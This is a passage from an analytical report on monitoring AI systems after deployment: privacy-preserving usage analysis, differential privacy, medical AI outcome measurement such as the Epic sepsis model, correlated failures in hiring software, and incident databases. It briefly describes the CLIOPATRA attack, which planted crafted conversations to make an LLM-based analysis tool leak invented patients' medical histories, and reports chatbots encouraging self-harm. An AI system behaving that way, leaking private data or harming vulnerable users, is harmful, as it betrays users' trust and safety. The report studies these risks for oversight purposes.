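A small percentage can also mean a large number of messages. Only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but at the June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion messages a day, that is roughly 50 million a day.

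### How privacy limits hide small harms

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells people with a particular heart condition to stop taking their medicine, and 300 people receive this advice in a month. If the developer hides every group with fewer than 1,000 accounts, staff will never see this group. The software will discard it or merge it into a larger group, such as "questions about medicines", which looks ordinary.

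Lowering the minimum might not help, because developers usually analyse a sample. If the 300 conversations are among 100 million and the developer samples 1 million, only about three of them will be in the sample, so even a minimum of 50 would exclude them.

The developer could first select every conversation about heart medicines and then group only those. Anthropic did something similar before the 2024 US elections, when it selected conversations about politics and voting. Selecting by subject works well if somebody already suspects a problem with that subject. The developer could also combine several months of data. With 300 new people affected each month, the group would pass the limit of 1,000 in the fourth month, by which time the chatbot would have misled up to 1,200 people.

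When OpenAI linked ChatGPT use to occupations, it reported only on groups of at least 100 people. If the data included 99 anaesthesiologists, they would appear only in a broader category such as "medical professionals", or not at all.

Anthropic handles the conflict by running Clio in two ways. For research, it applies the minimum sizes and the final privacy check. For safety work, it drops both, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Those staff could find the 300 patients if enough of the patients' conversations were in the sample, but outside researchers could not, because they receive only the research version.

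### Differential privacy

Minimum group sizes make it harder to identify people, but they do not guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio by adding conversations designed to make its descriptions reveal someone else's private information. The targets were invented patients. The researchers could extract a patient's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases when they knew only the patient's age, gender and one symptom. The attack worked less often when Clio analysed more conversations.

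Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, since outsiders learn which period a study covers only after it has ended. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic now lets outside researchers design studies, and that these researchers or people they know could use what they learn in advance. Even then, the target's conversation would have to be in the sample, which is unlikely for any particular person. The experiment shows that Clio's protections can all fail together, but not that Anthropic has exposed a real user.

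Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A method has this property if its results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation in the data. Someone who studies the results can then learn very little about that conversation. Formally, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ,

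where M is the method, δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including a conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 5, the limit is 148 times. Software usually achieves this by adding random noise, for example by reporting a group of 1,000 conversations as 996 or 1,003.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to chatbot conversations at Google. The system adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups and counts their members. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a model writes a description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation.

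The team ran Urania on public conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified version of Clio. The values of ε below add up the amounts for each step:

| Setting | Total ε | Groups | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | About 3,700 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | About 3,300 | 46% |
| High privacy | 5 | About 300 | 8% |

Without any noise, the coverage was 91 per cent. The first setting keeps most of the topics, but with an ε of 17 the formal limit is a factor of about 24 million, which guarantees almost no privacy. Actual leaks may be much smaller. The high-privacy setting gives a more meaningful guarantee but loses nearly all the topics. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noise removes some kinds of conversation more than others, but they could not tell which. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for a harm that affects 300 people.

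Urania's privacy guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so someone who discusses the same illness with a chatbot every day gets weaker protection.

Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its Nano Banana image generator to do, as *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes. Researchers are still looking for better compromises. *SHIP* (2026) compares Urania with other methods that offer formal guarantees.

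### What Anthropic disclosed about misuse in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how people use Claude. The teams used Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

Some of the groups showed people breaking Anthropic's rules, for instance by seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic passes such findings to its Safeguards team for review. The company also gave most of these groups to the outside researchers and released them to the public. It edited or withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. This affected between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups that staff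 reviewed, depending on the study.

The rule is sensible, because describing a working trick would help other people use it. But the announcement doesn't say whether the Safeguards team closed any accounts or fixed the safeguards, or whether Anthropic warned other developers, whose models may be vulnerable to the same tricks. The 2024 paper does say that Anthropic removed the spam accounts, but not how many. The two documents show what kinds of misuse Anthropic found, but not how much of it the company stopped.

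### Tools for AI agents

An AI agent can send emails, edit files or make payments, so a record of what somebody typed covers only part of how the agent was used. Agents take these actions through tools, which many developers publish using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more tools. Outsiders can monitor published servers without access to anyone's conversations.

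In *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers and used a language model to sort them by whether they read information, analyse it or act on the outside world. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Most supported software work. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

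The institute developed the monitor with the Bank of England. A regulator that sees payment tools spreading can question companies before agents handle much money. Published tools can also give early notice of what large developers will offer. For example, somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar tool in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own to Claude.

The figures are a rough guide to use. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download does not show whether an agent ever used a tool. The study counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so someone who installs an email server only to read messages also adds to the count for sending them. The data also leaves out companies' private tools and many of the connections built into chatbots.

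Downloads of general-purpose tools are harder to interpret because they don't show what the tools are used for. A web browser tool, for example, can book a train or send spam. General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads during the study. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents begin to write their own tools as they need them. In February 2026, 62 per cent of new servers already showed signs that an AI system had helped to write them.

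A list of servers running on the internet goes out of date even faster than a list of published code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 41.6 per cent of confirmed servers disappeared between scans about 72 hours apart. A regulator using a month-old list might find that many of the servers have gone and new ones have replaced them.

### Open-weight models on private machines

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no logs for a system like Clio to group and no accounts to close. The developer can count downloads, but one download may serve one student or a company with thousands of staff, and people can share copies that nobody counts.

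Some evidence is still available elsewhere. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can monitor their requests, as Anthropic does. Someone who runs a model privately may still download a public agent tool, and the download may appear in data like Stein's. That data wouldn't show which model or task the tool was for. Social networks may notice spam, banks may notice fraudulent payments, and victims may notice the harm. By then the misuse has happened, and it may be impossible to tell which model somebody used, if any.

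This also makes developers' own figures harder to interpret. If Anthropic bans a spammer who then switches to a private model, misuse of Claude falls, but the amount of spam may not.

Private use of commercial models can also be hard to monitor. Anthropic excludes some customers from Clio, including trusted organisations whose data it has contractually agreed not to retain.

### The surveillance objection

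People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and they may object to a company's software searching those conversations for patterns, even if no employee sees them. A tool that can find coordinated spam could also find people who criticise a government. Descriptions of groups can harm people without identifying any individual, for instance by linking a small religious community to a sensitive subject.

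Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge these risks. They argue that society needs to know how people use AI, and that publishing the method is better than using it in secret. They consulted civil liberties experts, and Clio does not support analysis by location. These are real safeguards, but most are Anthropic's own choices, which the company could change.

The objection that this analysis is surveillance is weaker for research on broad trends, because the results describe groups and the researchers do not see conversations. When the analysis is used for safety, it is surveillance in the ordinary sense, since staff can trace a suspicious pattern to particular accounts and close them. That can be justified, as it is when a bank looks for fraud, but users should know that it happens.

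Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. The page limits its privacy assurances to certain purposes, and the 2024 paper explains that safety runs work differently. A user who read only the assurances could easily miss this. Access depends on a person's role:

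| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Most Anthropic staff | Group descriptions and totals from research runs |
| A small number of authorised staff | Results linked to accounts, and individual conversations when they have a permitted reason |
| Outside researchers in the pilot | Group descriptions and totals that Anthropic has reviewed |
| The public | What Anthropic chooses to release |

Users' control over whether their conversations are included varies between studies. OpenAI left out people who had opted out of having their data used for training. For METR's study, Anthropic used coding sessions only from people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the ordinary Claude conversations in the other two studies.

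It is also unclear how long the data is kept. Tamkin and colleagues refer to Anthropic's retention policies but don't give a period for Clio's summaries or results. OpenAI's study is clearer about employment data, which the outside supplier deleted when the study ended. Deleting conversations quickly protects users, but staff then can't search them for a harm that comes to light a year later.

### Who decides what to publish

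Tamkin and colleagues write that competition discourages developers from publishing usage data, because rivals could use it to learn about their customers. Developers have even less incentive to publish evidence of harm. A developer can release a study of how people learn languages while withholding evidence that its model encouraged a group of users to harm themselves, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

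Anthropic's pilot is a step forward because the outside teams chose their own questions and may publish findings that embarrass the company. The Stanford team, for example, found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo.

But Anthropic picked three groups it already knew, ran the analysis itself, and had the final say on which data to share. Its contracts let it review the work for privacy, accuracy, information that could help people misuse Claude, and its own confidential information, which could cover a lot.

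Anthropic also paid for a privacy audit. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the groups Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic then planned to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Larger groups will protect users better but hide more small harms. The auditors checked whether the published data revealed too much, but Anthropic describes no similar check on whether it had left out something the public needed to know.

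## Measuring outcomes for affected people

A developer's logs usually end with the model's answer and rarely show whether a patient recovered, an applicant found work or a borrower kept up the payments. Somebody has to follow these people to find out, which usually takes longer and costs more than monitoring the model.

### How an accurate model can do harm

Suppose a hospital uses a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. The hospital then cuts its night staff, and nurses take two hours to respond to a warning instead of 20 minutes. More patients die, although the model is as accurate as before. At another hospital, doctors give antibiotics after every warning, including the many false ones, and some patients suffer side effects from antibiotics they didn't need. A monitor that only compares predictions with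 diagnoses would miss both problems.

Few developers of medical AI have measured what happens to patients. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and journals for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a link to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated outcomes such as deaths, complications or readmissions for three devices. The search could have missed unpublished work, and software that sharpens a scan may not need a trial of its effect on deaths.

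### Why outcomes are hard to observe

Some outcomes arrive late. A model that reads scans may miss a tumour that nobody finds for three years. If the developer replaces the model every year, hospitals will be using the fourth version when doctors discover the first one's mistakes. Recent results also tend to look too good. Hardly anyone defaults in the first months of a loan, so a bank's newest loans seem the safest. The bank has to compare loans of the same age, for example by calculating what share of each month's borrowers defaulted within a year of borrowing.

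Other outcomes never appear, such as whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Suppose a bank's model wrongly gives low scores to people who have recently moved to the country. The bank turns nearly all of them away, and its records show only a low default rate among the people it accepted. If the bank trains its next model on those records, that model will have almost no examples of recent arrivals repaying, and the mistake can continue for years.

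The model can also change the outcome it predicts. After a correct sepsis warning, doctors may treat the patient early enough to prevent any organ damage. The hospital's records then show no sepsis, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Suppose a model gives warnings for 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors ignore the warnings, 20 per cent turn out to be right, but this falls to 10 per cent if early treatment prevents half of the cases. The model then looks half as good because the hospital has spared 100 people a dangerous illness. A new model trained on these records could learn that the warning signs are harmless.

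Warnings can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis automatically from hospital records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted patients as having sepsis if their organ function had worsened and staff had both tested them for infection and given them antibiotics. A warning might lead a doctor to order the test and the drugs for someone whose organ function has worsened for another reason. That patient would then count as a sepsis case, and the warning as correct.

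Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found that sepsis was about as common after the model was introduced as before. This is reassuring, but the rate could also have stayed the same because prevented cases offset wrongly added ones. Their definition also leaves out patients whom nobody treated, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed did not count against the model.

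### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Three years later, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores with the patients' records. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

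| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Only 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert could have sped up treatment for few of them.

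Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to a disagreement over how to determine who had sepsis and when it began. Epic had used billing codes to identify cases and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

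Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and it did better than the first version at all of them. For each system they found the score at which the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

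| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have missed many more patients. The figures also exclude people who developed sepsis in their first hour of care before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, so catching 60 per cent of the rest means catching about 42 per cent of the total.

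The burden on staff depends on how soon after an alert sepsis must develop for the alert to count as useful. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who develops it at any time during the stay. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported that it performed poorly, according to figures that Epic gave to Wong and colleagues. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version.

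### Ways to get better evidence

Expert review of a random sample can correct for faulty records. The sample has to include people for whom the model raised no alert. In the 2021 study, someone who checked only the alerts would have found that 12 per cent were right, but would have learned nothing about the 1,709 cases the model missed. A random sample of 500 stays without an alert would have contained about 27 of those missed cases. The reviewers should not see the model's score, because it might influence their judgement.

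Asking a clinician to look at every AI result is a weaker check than it sounds. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, pointed out that a brief glance at an X-ray does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he advised hospitals to audit whether the human check works. Hospitals could do this by mixing in cases with known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers find.

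Expert review is expensive, so the FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that would assess AI-written radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The project covers a million examinations, far more than radiologists could reread. But radiologists would still need to check a sample of the jury's assessments, since its models may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report.

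Random checks can reveal outcomes that a model's decisions would otherwise prevent anyone from observing. Suppose a bank picks 200 applicants at random from those its model would refuse, and lends each of them a small sum. If the model predicts that 40 per cent will default and only 30 people (15 per cent) do, the model is badly wrong about this group. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The bank loses some money, and it has to keep the loans small because borrowers are also harmed by debts they cannot repay. A hospital can do something similar by giving an extra blood test to a random sample of patients its model did not flag.

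A hospital needs a comparison group to find out whether a model helps. It can first run the model without showing staff its scores or warnings, so that the model cannot affect treatment. It can then switch the warnings on in a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare wards that have them with wards still waiting. If a bad flu season raises deaths everywhere, they will rise in both groups. A hospital that only compared this year with last year could wrongly blame the model.

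Once staff rely on a tool, it is hard to turn it off for a comparison. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the Epic model silently side by side, but the hospitals needed the alerts to care for patients. The best time to set up a comparison is before the first ward starts using the model.

Even a good comparison needs a lot of patients. About one in ten of the sepsis patients in the 2026 study died in hospital. If a better model reduced that from 10 to 9 per cent, researchers would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months, so it would need nearly seven years to collect 27,000. Comparing whole wards rather than individual patients usually requires even more patients. Hospitals therefore have to pool their results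 to detect effects of this size.

### Monitoring medical AI in the US and the UK

The FDA has now authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central way to track how well they work in hospitals. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the agency had awarded it a contract to monitor the devices' performance in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse 12 months of data, and publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so useful results will take time.

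The hospitals would collect the data, and the FDA would pay ECRI to analyse it. Schabacker gave no figure for the contract when he discussed it in November. The hospitals would have costs too, because somebody has to extract the records and check the diagnoses. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association has urged the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address shortages of infrastructure and resources. If only large, well-funded hospitals take part, the results may not apply to small ones. The Epic model's results differed widely even among four large health systems.

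It is less clear who would act on a bad result. Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure rather than enforcing rules. A dashboard could help hospitals choose what to buy, and a hospital can stop using a device if someone there has the authority to do so. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. They need to name the people who can override a single result, suspend the device across a unit, and decide when it is safe to use again.

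The FDA also regulates only some healthcare AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so a surveillance system limited to authorised devices would miss the rest. Industry groups want the FDA to use its existing tools rather than create new ones. One of them, the Health Innovation Alliance, supports mandatory post-sale studies for high-risk devices and lighter oversight for others, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. But existing tools rely partly on complaints, and a patient whose sepsis a model missed may never know that a model was involved.

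MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in the UK on 10 September, groups its recommendations under three headings: proportionate lifecycle regulation, system-wide responsibility and safe management, and trust, transparency and predictability. Lifecycle regulation means that oversight continues after a product goes on sale. The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that people want accountability to remain clear and want someone to act on their concerns. The recommendations are for a future framework and do not bind anyone until the government or the regulator adopts them.

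According to *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026), Britain, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use. Harvey expects patients to benefit only if governments enforce and fund the monitoring. Otherwise, a developer could get a product onto the market with less evidence, on a promise of later checks that nobody carries out.

A trial period can make the decision to adopt an AI tool depend on evidence of its results. Yesil reports that draft UK guidance would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial instead of full adoption by the National Health Service. If the developers cannot show good results by then, the health service can decline to adopt the tools. But two years may be too short to see whether the tools reduce deaths, because prostate cancer often grows slowly.

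### When every system fails the same person

Each example so far has involved a single model, but people often deal with several. A patient or customer whom one system fails can try another, but this works only if the second system doesn't make the same mistake.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, developed a way to measure this. They put the results in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each system, and count the rows in which every system fails. They then compare that share with what would happen if the systems failed independently of each other. For three systems with failure rates f₁, f₂ and f₃, the expected share is

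f₁ × f₂ × f₃.

Suppose three employers each use a model that rejects 20 per cent of applicants, and everyone applies to all three. If the rejections are independent, 0.8 per cent of applicants will be rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the observed figure is 5 per cent, then among 100,000 applicants, 5,000 would get no interview offer instead of 800. Each employer's rejection rate would still be 20 per cent, so none of them would notice anything unusual.

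Toups and colleagues applied the measure to nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text, and the researchers had results for 11 datasets, with three systems tested on each. All three failed together more often than independence would predict on every dataset. The expected shares in this selection follow from the error rates in the paper:

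| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FER+ (faces) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 2%, 2.5%, 8% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

The ratio of actual to expected shared failures can mislead when systems are accurate. On FLUENT, shared failures were about 260 times as common as expected but affected only one recording in 100. On DIGIT, they were about five times as common as expected and affected one recording in eight. A monitor should report both the ratio and the number of people affected.

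Better models did little to reduce the failures that all three systems shared. When one system improved between 2020 and 2022, only about 10 per cent of the improvement came on items that both of the others got wrong, although such items made up 27 per cent of its earlier mistakes. Amazon's system became more accurate on WAIMAI from 2020 to 2021 and corrected 78 items that all three had got wrong. But it also started getting 78 other items wrong that the other two already got wrong, so the number of shared failures stayed the same.

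The systems may fail on the same items because those items are harder. People disagreed more about the facial expressions that all the systems got wrong, but the systems also failed together on some faces that people found easy. Shared training data or components could be another cause, but Toups and colleagues could not test this because the companies disclose so little about their systems.

Human experts also make the same mistakes as each other. On 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy results, two dermatologists' results overlapped more than those of two AI models. But on the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. A second AI opinion may therefore be worth less to patients with dark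 skin than to others.

### Shared hiring software

Evidence from real decisions is rare. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company reuses an applicant's game results for other jobs for 330 days, so one bad session can count against someone many times.

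Ten per cent of the people who applied for four positions received no recommendation for any of them. If every position had independently turned down the average 41.8 per cent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Four per cent of those who applied for ten positions received no recommendation. The researchers treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection because employers with thousands of applicants rarely look at people whom the software does not recommend.

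For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which another team had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was close to what would be expected if each company had decided independently. This suggests that the shared vendor contributed to the pattern in the pymetrics data, though the jobs and the applicants also differed.

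The rejected applicants were suitable for some jobs. The team had pymetrics run about 940 applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. In a more realistic simulation, they had to apply for 25 positions to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

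Combining data from many employers can also hide discrimination. US regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that about 11 per cent failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received more than a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. Audits of hiring software, such as those New York City requires, can miss this if they use only the combined figures. The true extent is uncertain because only 40 per cent of applicants stated their race.

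*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether shared hiring software leaves more people without work. If three firms have one job each and rank the applicants identically, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and the third hires the one after that. Three people get jobs, just as they would if the firms ranked applicants differently, although the software changes which three.

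This is a good objection where the number of jobs is fixed and firms work down a list of applicants until they fill them all. It is weaker if the same people end up at the bottom every time, since being out of work for years is worse than being out of work for a few weeks. It does not apply to medical diagnosis or speech recognition, where a correct result for one person does not prevent a correct result for another.

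Many employers can now choose from different language models, but software from different vendors may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to do so.

### Who could collect the data

An employer knows whom it rejected, but usually not whether other employers rejected the same people. A vendor such as pymetrics can see these repeated rejections across its own customers, and a regulator could require it to report how many people it never recommends. Somebody would have to link vendors' records to cover several of them. In lending, credit bureaus already record many applications, but usually not whether the lender refused them.

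Linked records could be misused, since a list of people whom every employer has rejected could become a blacklist. A regulator or a trusted research body could hold the records, replace names with codes and publish only totals. Applicants could also volunteer their results, as people do in medical studies, but those with bad experiences might be more likely to take part.

Toups and colleagues point out that no single company is responsible for failures that arise from many companies' decisions, so none has much reason to look for them. Bommasani and colleagues could look for them because pymetrics gave them its data under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto their findings. The data stops in 2022, and their access ended in December 2025. Researchers would need new data to learn whether more people are now being rejected by every employer they apply to, and a vendor can refuse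 to provide it unless the law requires disclosure.

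## Collecting reports of harm

People harmed by an AI system can notice problems that no monitor was set up to find. A woman who loses a job offer because of a faulty identity check knows that something went wrong, but not whether it is happening to anyone else. Several organisations collect accounts of harm, mostly from the news, so that others can look for patterns.

### How incident databases work

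The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Volunteers send in news articles, court filings and other public documents, and editors sort them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by about May 2026, only 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

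The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an incident to involve alleged harm or near harm. Editors also ask whether it would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. It is near harm if a bank employee stops a customer from paying a fraudster who used a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

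Each event gets one numbered record. Editors attach every document about the event to that record, even a lawsuit filed a year later. If the same system harms somebody else in a very similar way, editors treat that as a separate incident and call it a variant.

Researchers then classify the incidents. In one scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two people classify each incident independently and others review their work, according to the AI Incident Database. But reviewers cannot supply facts missing from the news articles. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about causes and severity is unavoidable. In an example from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the cause of a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities is classified as "distributional bias", which gives an engineer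 little idea of what to fix.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a second database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which is almost entirely automatic. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news service groups articles about the same event and passes on the events that mention AI.
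2. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models also classify each article separately. If most of the articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, the label changes.
4. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the country and type of harm, using three of the articles.
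5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. It is likely to treat later articles as a new event, so a death, the resulting lawsuit and the verdict could be recorded as three incidents.

By about May 2026, the AIID listed 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. These counts can't be directly compared as measures of harm, because the OECD's monitor includes duplicates and articles about general trends that describe no particular event.

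### Why counts are not rates

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

If the number of reported harms doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, people may be using it twice as much, or journalists may be paying more attention. Aviation can separate these explanations because airlines know how far they carry people. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. But hardly anyone outside the developers knows how often people use a particular AI system.

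Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the missing numbers for one kind of harm, chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm or fail to discourage it. They combined OpenAI's published figures on such conversations with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots:

| United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
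| Individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The OECD entries rose almost tenfold, but most were duplicates or general articles. The estimated number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds while the number of conversations tripled, so the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from about 60 to 33 per cent. Chatbots were probably getting safer per conversation, even though the total harm grew.

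These estimates are rough, because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT and that 0.15 per cent of users raise the subject each week. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their figures, their model gave a probability of only 59 per cent that use had grown while harm per conversation fell. Even so, the estimates are more informative than the number of news stories, which would have made it look as if chatbots were becoming far more dangerous.

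The share of harms that reach a database is also hard to estimate. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, record it and tell a journalist or an editor. The database's editors then have to find the story and accept it. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, only about one in 64 would appear. Spectacular failures involving English speakers are much more likely to appear, while a credit model that penalises certain postcodes in a poor country may never do so. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AIID's media reports are almost exclusively in English.

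Companies seldom fill the gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third database into 9,001 incidents, and compared them with the filings in which US-listed companies must tell investors about important risks. For 1,901 incidents, they had company filings from both before and after the incident. In half of these, neither filing disclosed that type of risk. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents themselves.

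The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, and Google's parent company mentioned no such risk in its filings. That isn't necessarily a breach, because companies only have to disclose what matters to investors in these filings.

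The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. If cyberattacks dominate the news for a month, privacy's share falls even if just as many people lose their privacy.

### What a study of 480 incidents can show

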